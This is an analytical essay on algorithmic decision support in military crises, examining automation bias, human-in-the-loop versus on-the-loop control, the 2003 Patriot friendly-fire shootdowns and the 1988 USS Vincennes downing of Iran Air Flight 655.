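# Algorithmic decision support in military crises and the erosion of human judgment

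## What does decision support do, and where does the human stand?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a classification, an estimate or a recommendation, and leaves the decision formally to that person. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and staffing. They also use them in decisions about force, to identify a radar contact, choose which building to strike, or predict an adversary's next move.

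Decision support is much older than the current wave of AI. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace it in air defence to the 1950s. Before then, gunners put up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever threatened them. Long-range bombers then forced defenders to intercept farther out, with missiles that cost too much to fire in a barrage. Somebody had to choose which unit would fire one missile, or two at most, at each bomber, and computers took over part of that work. By the 1970s a US Army system named Missile Minder recommended which unit should engage which aircraft, and operators could let it send the commands too. Patriot, a missile system the Army fielded in the early 1980s, built some of the same logic into the weapon.

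Software of that kind follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. Many newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can sort through video or phone records that nobody could write rules for, but it is often hard to trace how they produced a given output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review the best-known cases, including the US Project Maven, which searches imagery for possible targets, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which reportedly helped pick targets in Gaza. They are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, which is a fair complaint, though the term is now standard.

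### One contact, from radar to missile

Air defence is the easiest place to see who does what, because the steps come in a fixed order. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the operating modes of Patriot with those of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard counterpart. Suppose a radar detects an object approaching fast from 80 kilometres away.

The first job is to detect an object. The radar's computer separates the object's echo from the background noise and puts a symbol on a screen. People have chosen where the radar stands and how sensitive it is, but they do not look for echoes by eye.

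Next the computer joins successive echoes into a track with a position, course, speed and height, while the crew watches. On Aegis, the crew can also switch on a function that deletes tracks from the display when they match preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. This gives the crew less to monitor, but they cannot question a track they no longer see.

Then an operator or the system has to classify the track as friend, unknown or hostile. An operator can do this by hand from the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its response to Identification Friend or Foe, a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Patriot and Aegis can also assign the label automatically. A missing reply proves little about whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns crews that the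 identification equipment may be faulty.

If the track looks threatening, the system can recommend an engagement. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threatening tracks and leaves the crew to engage. Aegis has a similar setting. A person must approve before a missile is launched, and can first consider information the computer may not have, such as a radio call from a pilot, an airline timetable, or the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom a unit may use force.

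The last step is to fire, which both systems can do without human approval. In their automatic modes, they engage any track that meets set parameters unless a person halts the engagement.

Each step uses the output of the previous one. If the label is wrong, the recommendation based on it looks as sound as one based on a correct label. An officer approving a shot at a "hostile" track can catch the error only by checking the track's height, speed and transponder data. In the automatic modes, people exercise much of their judgement earlier, when they set the parameters without knowing what the system will encounter.

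So no single level of automation describes such a weapon. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made this point about automation in general in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Official categories use a much narrower test. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon can find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator and time the shot, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

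### Four kinds of output

The person at the console may receive displayed data, a classification, a probability or score, or a recommended action.

Software filters the data that appears on a display, but the viewer still has to interpret it, for example by deciding what it means that a track is at 3,000 metres and climbing. When software also classifies the track, it interprets the data for the viewer and hides the uncertainty. A label such as "hostile" often means that a score passed a cut-off somebody chose in advance. If the cut-off is 60%, tracks scoring 61% and 99% get the same label on the screen.

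A probability or score keeps the uncertainty visible, but someone has to decide what value is high enough to act on. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly used phone metadata in Pakistan to score people on how closely they resembled couriers for terrorist groups. Such scores are easy to misread when the thing sought is rare. In an invented example, one person in 10,000 is a courier, and a program flags every courier but also one in 1,000 innocent people. Among 10,000 people, it would flag about eleven, about ten of them innocent. A reader who hears that the program wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people will probably guess that far fewer of those flagged are innocent.

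A recommended action goes further than other kinds of decision support because it includes a judgement about what is worth doing. "Engage this track now" implies that the threat justifies a missile and that the risk of a mistake is tolerable. Such a recommendation can be bad even when the underlying classification is accurate.

Decision support that processes more of the data can reduce users' work but leave them with a poorer understanding of the problem. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave users detailed data with light filtering. The other first ran a search algorithm, then showed the narrowed options graphically. In preliminary results, military users found that the detailed display required too much work and that the graphical one left out information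 they needed to understand the problem fully.

### Approval and veto

With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, whereas with a human on the loop it acts unless a person stops it in time. These are levels five and six on a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. The two arrangements can give identical results as long as the operator is alert and has time to respond. If the operator doesn't respond, only the system with a human on the loop fires. On Patriot, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto, according to Cummings and colleagues.

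To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that the operator fails to react in time in one case in five, perhaps because three other tracks need attention. Suppose also that an operator who does react lets through 10% of wrong recommendations and 95% of right ones.

| | Wrong recommendation ends in a shot | Right recommendation ends in a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 0.8 × 10% = 8% | 0.8 × 95% = 76% |
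| Veto possible | 20% + 8% = 28% | 20% + 76% = 96% |

Moving from approval to veto adds 20 points to both columns, because nobody reacted in that share of cases. This is probably a good trade against a salvo of ballistic missiles aimed at a city, but a very bad one when many friendly aircraft are flying, because the extra wrong shots are then likely to be fratricide, mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces.

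In this example, the operator contributes only through the gap between 10% and 95%. If hurry or habit closes that gap and the operator approves 95% of all recommendations, a human is still in the loop and the log still shows a person's approval before every launch. But the approval has become a nominal check, a step that the procedure requires but that does not separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

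The labels also describe a machine's operating mode more than the machine itself. Patriot operators can switch between semi-automatic and automatic mode during a battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised one. It gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described operators making the final call on each target, which puts them in the loop.

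### Relying too much and too little

Either way, the person's job is supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and occasionally stepping in. An example is an operator who watches a group of Tomahawk cruise missiles steer themselves and now and then redirects one. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment on a futuristic version of this task, in which operators performed significantly worse with sixteen missiles than with eight or twelve. Having too little to do also causes problems. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching a mostly quiet display for more than about half an hour.

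Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a crew might fire on a track because the software labelled it a missile, even though the flight plan on their desk shows a friendly jet. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine failed to flag, as when a watch officer overlooks a low-flying drone because no alarm sounded.

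A single disaster does not prove automation bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a sensible operator who follows it will still sometimes be wrong. The case for bias is much stronger when contrary evidence was available and nobody used it, or when people using the system make more errors than people without it.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. For example, after a week of false alarms, a ship's officer might dismiss a correct missile warning in favour of a lookout's worse guess. That reaction is understandable, and Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust was slow to recover after automation had failed.

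Designers and trainers want calibrated trust, which is reliance that rises and falls with the system's accuracy. A battery crew has it if they let the software handle ballistic missiles, which it identifies well, but check by radio before engaging anything that might be an aircraft. Calibrated trust is hard to achieve. Hawley and colleagues cite a study in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed, presumably because people had stopped looking for failures.

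### Crisis and escalation

A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders believe that something vital is at stake, fighting may break out or spread, and they have little time. Escalation is a step that raises the level, scope or likelihood of violence in a confrontation. Sinking a ship after weeks of warning shots raises the level. Striking a base in a third country widens the scope. Putting bombers on alert can make war more likely even though it hurts nobody.

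A crisis can escalate without anyone in government wanting it to. For example, a missile crew with a radar picture, a label and a few seconds to decide may misread a track and shoot down a neutral country's airliner, which may lead to a wider conflict. A president who reads an assessment that the enemy is about to attack and orders a strike first escalates deliberately, based on an estimate of the enemy's intentions and a list of options. Better aircraft identification could prevent the loss of the airliner but would do very little to prevent the president's order.

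One can lead to the other. The government whose airliner was shot down cannot easily tell whether the shot was a mistake or policy. If it responds as though the shot was policy, leaders on both sides then have a deliberate choice to make. Firing also does not always escalate a crisis. A crew that intercepts a real missile may spare its government the pressure to retaliate for a ship that was hit.

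Much more is known about the software crews use than about the software presidents use. Nadibaidze and colleagues found that most examples reported up to September 2024 involved running operations and battles, with few details about strategic use.

One question about any decision support system is whether its advice makes people more or less willing to use force. A fair test compares people who had the advice with people who faced the same situation without it, because a commander who fires after a recommendation might have fired anyway.

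Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement, and that approvers can turn into "rubber stamps". At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether the human check is real is a separate question from whether decision support makes officers more cautious. A system could make officers more cautious overall even if they approve individual targets without real scrutiny, and officers who check every recommendation carefully could still use more force than they would have without it.

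## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

US Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted all three as fratricide but judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

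Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles in that war and had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, and this exception led to the first shootdown.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait, the second of a pair returning from Iraq. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An identification query got no response. The crew fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

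The query provided little independent check on Patriot's label. The software already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for labelling a track a hostile missile, so when no reply came, the crew learned nothing beyond what the label already reflected.

The crew had little other information. Their battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The British board thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It concluded that the Tornado's transponder did have a fault, most likely a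 power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. If the power had failed, the Mode 1 codes might not have helped either, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, but he mentions the figure only in passing. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its estimate is probably better, unless the two figures measure different intervals. The difference matters because the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, as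 the aircraft's flight path was changing. A crew with a minute could wait a little, but almost nobody would wait if they had ten seconds and saw what looked like a missile aimed at their own radar.

The rules of engagement allowed Patriot crews to fire. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. The British board partly blamed the rules for doing too little to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled.

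### The F-16, 24 March

A day later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, according to a Central Command statement carried by Fox News. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery belonged to the enemy.

Officials gave few details of what the Patriot crew saw or what rules the pilot was following. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock as preparation for a launch. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), nobody was at the console because the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that is true, this was the most fully automated of the three incidents, but StrategyPage is a weak source for the claim, and the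 Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't mention it.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

Commanders had changed their procedures by the time Lieutenant Nathan White flew his F/A-18 back from a mission over south-central Iraq. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that after the Tornado was shot down, units left the software in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give commanders a chance to review the decision first.

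Shortly after midnight, a ballistic missile symbol appeared on the screens of a unit named Echo Battery. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account of what the screens showed. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battery earlier in the war and relied on unnamed sources for this night. His sources said that the track had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's position, and that it didn't resemble any of the false tracks the soldiers had seen before.

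The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings that two batteries and the battalion's command post all took the jet for a missile, and that each report made the other units "increasingly confident". The three reports were much weaker evidence than independent reports would have been, because they came from linked units that used the same kind of radar and software.

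Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the officer either didn't know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. So in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire, while in the official account people did, because of a wrong label. Hawley's version is probably more accurate, since his team had read the boards' reports and Riggs's sources had described the same sequence 13 years earlier. But it may be impossible to prove, because according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

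The crew had only seconds, and the interceptors launched before anyone pressed the tab that would have shown whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Checking might not have saved White, because accounts of the track differ. Hawley's 2017 account attributes it to electromagnetic interference. In that account there was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft instead, so the speed on the screen might have been that of the phantom missile. Central Command, and Hawley in 2007, said that the system had misclassified an aircraft as a missile, in which case the speed should have revealed the error.

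Riggs reports that the battalion could launch without approval from higher command, and that he saw no change to this rule despite weeks of false tracks. Investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the procedures were not named in the published summary.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery was tracking the lead aircraft of White's flight. The aircraft's symbol also changed to that of a ballistic missile, and Alpha received orders to launch. Its officers waited, looked more closely at the flight data and decided not to fire. They had more time than Echo because they were farther back.

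### What the 18% rate means

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This 18% fratricide rate led Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, to ask for Hawley's study.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The rate would have been 10% with one fewer shootdown and 25% with one more. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and it probably understates the uncertainty because it treats the engagements as independent, even though the crews shared software, training and orders.

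The rate is also much higher than the risk to a friendly aircraft on any one flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one for every 20,000. If a battery force engaged all nine enemy missiles and correctly left alone 99.995% of friendly flights, about two of its eleven engagements would still be against friends. This is the problem of rare targets again, which the Defense Science Board emphasizes. There were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile engaged, and about 60 Patriot units watching them, which meant millions of chances to make a mistake.

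Most mistaken labels did not lead to a launch. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. People, such as Alpha's officers, prevented some launches, and the software's own filters probably prevented others, because Patriot also predicts where a missile will land. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that units ignored six real Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

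### Where the errors came from

The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but the British board, the US Army and Hawley's team agree on many points.

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world. A Tornado starting its descent met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

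The Army had plenty of warning that the software could mislabel tracks. According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests had exposed the problem, but neither software upgrades nor crew training fully solved it. Riggs cites an internal Army report of false missile tracks at a battery in Jordan before the invasion, which nobody told units in Kuwait about. He was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. They later told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

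The Mode 4 identification equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises before it performed badly in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also found that US air defence systems did not share their tracks nearly as well as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. A contractor's engineer told him that they had adapted Safeguard's engagement logic for Patriot. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile was hardly a concern, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where other aircraft fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in 1991 because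 Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war, but Hawley says that the Army came home "very full of itself" and cut both the training and the experience of its crews.

The remaining training consisted largely of drills, in which crews practised routines until they were fast, mostly against generic threats. According to the British board, they had not practised spotting false alarms. Hawley quotes the culture's motto as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and the British board described the crews' training in much the same terms. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

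That culture had some justification. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and the first Iraqi missile that a Patriot battery destroyed was threatening an assembly area that held 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Crews who stopped to question every missile symbol might have let a real missile through. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. In 2003, however, missile attacks were rare and many friendly aircraft were flying.

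### Could a better crew have held fire?

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". Crews can't tell the software's wrong recommendations from its right ones if they don't know how it fails or what evidence would reveal a failure, so their approval is only a nominal check. Hawley complains that developers and users have claimed human control when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

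One way to test this is to ask whether the console operators could have corrected each cause once the track was on the screen. The answers below are judgements.

| Cause | Could the crew have corrected it at the time? |
|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad | No, but a crew who knew of the problem might have waited |
| Tornado's transponder silent | No |
| Mode 1 codes and data links missing | No |
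| Tornado's return route ignored the Patriot batteries | No |
| Rules too permissive | Partly, since they allowed a shot without requiring one |
| False missile track on 2 April | Perhaps, with time to study the flight data |
| Launchers brought to ready in automatic mode | Yes, if the officer had remembered the mode |

The crews had no control over about half of these. For the Tornado, Hawley's claim fits what happened but explains it too narrowly. The crew's decision added little to the software's, partly because the crew was poorly trained and partly because it was isolated. With no data link and no reply from the aircraft, an expert crew in the same van would have had hardly any evidence to weigh against the symbol. Experts might have waited a few seconds longer, which may have been enough in this case, but that depended on the Tornado changing its flight path.

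If Hawley's account of the order is right, the F/A-18 case was different because someone did exercise judgement. They chose to get ready without firing, but getting ready caused the system to launch. Knowing which mode the system was in would have prevented this, though more skill at reading tracks would not. A design that let the crew get ready without triggering a launch would also have prevented it.

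Alpha Battery is the best evidence that a crew could make a difference, though its officers had time that Echo's lacked. Echo's behaviour changed within a day. Riggs's sources told him that on 3 April Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

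Echo's soldiers had not been retrained overnight, but they had just learned from terrible experience that a convincing missile track could be wrong. This suggests that part of what crews lacked was easy to provide. They needed to be told that the system made this kind of mistake, and how often. But Echo's trust in the system still wasn't calibrated. If one of the fifteen tracks had been real, the battery would probably have ignored it too.

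Hawley has come to doubt that training alone can solve the problem. In 2017 he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a system like this, and that reliable supervision of complex automation might be unreasonable to expect. This view is much more pessimistic than the claim people usually quote, and it counts against his own remedy.

### What the Army changed

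After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Controllers often cannot approve a shot at a ballistic missile in time, so in practice this took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed stopping. The restriction shows that trusting a system too much can lead to limits that make it unusable.

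In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended two longer-term changes: the Army should redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the software, decided whether to fire, and it should develop much more expert crews. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes the training this would require. Crews would still learn the routines, but they would also practise with automation that fails and get proper feedback on their performance. The aim was "positive human control", defined as a decision to shoot or not that rests on conscious problem solving rather than on going along with the machine. The Defense Science Board wanted much the same, including exercises with "unbriefed surprises".

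The Army acted on some of this. It rewrote software and tried out a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, that would take the decision to fire away from two soldiers in a van. It tested the changes in 2006. Hawley reported in 2007 that the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required performance, and that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that using the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software nevertheless described the system as in good order.

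By 2017, Hawley reported real progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions, and begun using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question a classification, but it had not made the training substantially longer. Hawley is not a neutral judge, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode as early as 1992, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar diagnosis.

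### The Navy's Aegis and later shootdowns

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its habits. In their reading, the Army tended to trust the system, while the Navy tended to trust its people and used automation to carry out their intentions. The Army seems to have seen some merit in the Navy's arrangement, since Hawley likens the Fire Coordination Center to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, where a larger team shares one picture of the battle.

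This explanation is plausible, but comparing two services can't prove it. A Patriot battery near a busy air base has far more friendly aircraft overhead than most ships do, and the Navy has also shot down aircraft by mistake. An Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and another, the USS Gettysburg, shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The Navy was supposed to have better habits, but it had organisational failings too. Its inquiry into the 2024 incident blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among units (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*).

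The war with Iran has brought more fratricide, but so far almost no evidence about automation. On 2 March 2026, during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and gives no cause. Accounts differ on whether the weapon was fired from the ground. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a report, from three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three. President Trump later said that Kuwaiti forces had used Patriots, according to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*. Even if he is right, his statement doesn't establish which mode the batteries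 were in or what their crews saw.

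## Why did the Vincennes crew act against what its radar showed?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Patriot crews of 2003 fired at tracks that their software had wrongly labelled as missiles, but the Vincennes's Aegis system correctly recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off and sent a transponder code of the kind airliners use. The crew nevertheless became convinced that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

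The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar picture second by second and most of the buttons operators pressed. They had no recording of the crew's headset conversations, so the account of what was said relies on the crew's memory.

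### Seven minutes

Captain Will Rogers was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of them had fired near his ship's helicopter, and he had chased them at high speed. Samuel Cox, who directs the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the gunboat's fire was probably a warning and that the chase took the Vincennes into Iranian waters against standing orders.

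The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf the year before, and captains had since received rules that did not require them to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Standing orders required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

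The times below are Iranian local time, and the distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | Distance | Recorded height | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:13 | – | – | The Vincennes opens fire on the gunboats |
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | Flight 655 takes off 27 minutes late; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The track's number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
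| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | First radio warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | First warning on the civilian distress frequency; the identification supervisor announces an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 28 | 7,000 ft | The ship reports that it will fire at 20 miles; the regional commander agrees but tells it to warn the aircraft first |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 ft | The frigate USS Sides sends the last civilian-frequency warning; Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
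| 10:24:05 | 12 | 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. At 10:20 one of his two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre.

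One officer on the Vincennes read the track correctly. At about 10:21 he saw it rising through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning had no further effect.

By the end, the crew's picture differed from the recorded one in three ways.

| | Aegis recorded | Crew members reported or recalled |
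|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout | Descending; several recalled about 7,800 ft |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, a military signal, with a code that Iranian F-14s used |

Some of what the crew recalled probably happened after the missiles were fired. Fogarty's team noticed that the track did pass through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreckage fell.

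### How an airliner became an F-14

The military code almost certainly came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had a device that queried transponders within a range he selected. When the airliner appeared over Bandar Abbas, he pointed the device there and left it in place for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved out to sea with the airliner, but the device kept querying the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. The supervisor thought the reply came from the track he was watching.

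A crewman had checked the airline schedule for a flight that matched the radar track. Flight 655 was due out at 9:50 but left at 10:17, and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai made the listing harder to match. The schedule wasn't in the ship's computers or on its status boards. Shuger's *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?* describes the crewman searching through hundreds of pages of small print.

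After the supervisor announced an F-14, a colleague typed "F-14" next to the track on one of the large screens that the senior officers watched. From then on, the screen showed the track as a fighter, and the manually entered label looked like any other information on the display.

### The reported descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data over the headset circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Three others supported him, though they may only have been repeating what they had heard.

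According to Fogarty's team, the console operator may have read out only the distance, or mixed up distance and height. The aircraft was closing from 12 miles to 11 and then 10, at a height of about 12,000 feet. Somebody who heard "12, 11, 10" and took the numbers for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was diving.

Rogers has a different explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examines it. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the Sides reported it over the ships' shared data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and freed 4474, without alerting anybody. Another American ship then happened to give 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track on to the Vincennes. Rogers said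 that at the 20-mile point he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Anyone who typed in 4474 would have got data for the A-6, which was descending.

The tapes give this story some support. At 10:22 one console operator called up 4474 for five seconds, and the system returned a height of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. The airliner never flew faster than about 385 knots, so the A-6 would explain the crew's figure of 445 to 450 knots much better.

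Dotterway also plotted 18 heights that crew members recalled and compared them with the radar data. The recorded heights rose with time in almost a straight line (a correlation of 0.98). The recalled heights tended to fall, but with much more scatter (−0.49), and the gap widened to as much as 7,000 feet. She concluded that eight of the crew had been picking up data about the second aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty's team believed.

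Her statistics show that the recalled heights don't describe the airliner, but not where those heights came from. A crew that misheard distances, or remembered the falling wreckage, could have produced much the same pattern. The A-6 was also 110 miles away, which should have made anyone who read the whole entry suspicious.

A wrong reading of track 4474 at 10:22 also poorly explains the repeated reports of descent in the last half minute. The track disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so by roughly 10:23:40 at the latest, and the reports that reached Rogers began just after 10:23:45. The wrong reading could still have given the crew the idea of a descent, and a few crew members did recall one from 20 miles or more.

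The Fogarty report denies that tracks crossed over on the data link, but that finding only rules out a second aircraft using the number 4131 and doesn't address the reuse of 4474. Cox accepts the mix-up as fact, while a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Vicennes incident*, treats it as one possible explanation. The confusion over numbers probably contributed to the crew's decision, but it seems unlikely to explain it fully.

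### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty was puzzled that the testimony did not match the tapes, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event may unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was coming, even though his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. He worried that the officers were too absorbed in the gunboats to notice, so he used every gap in the headset traffic to warn them, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

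This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and said only that the concept "could" apply. The idea would also fit almost any mistake in the expected direction, so it works better as a description of what happened to the coordinator than as an explanation.

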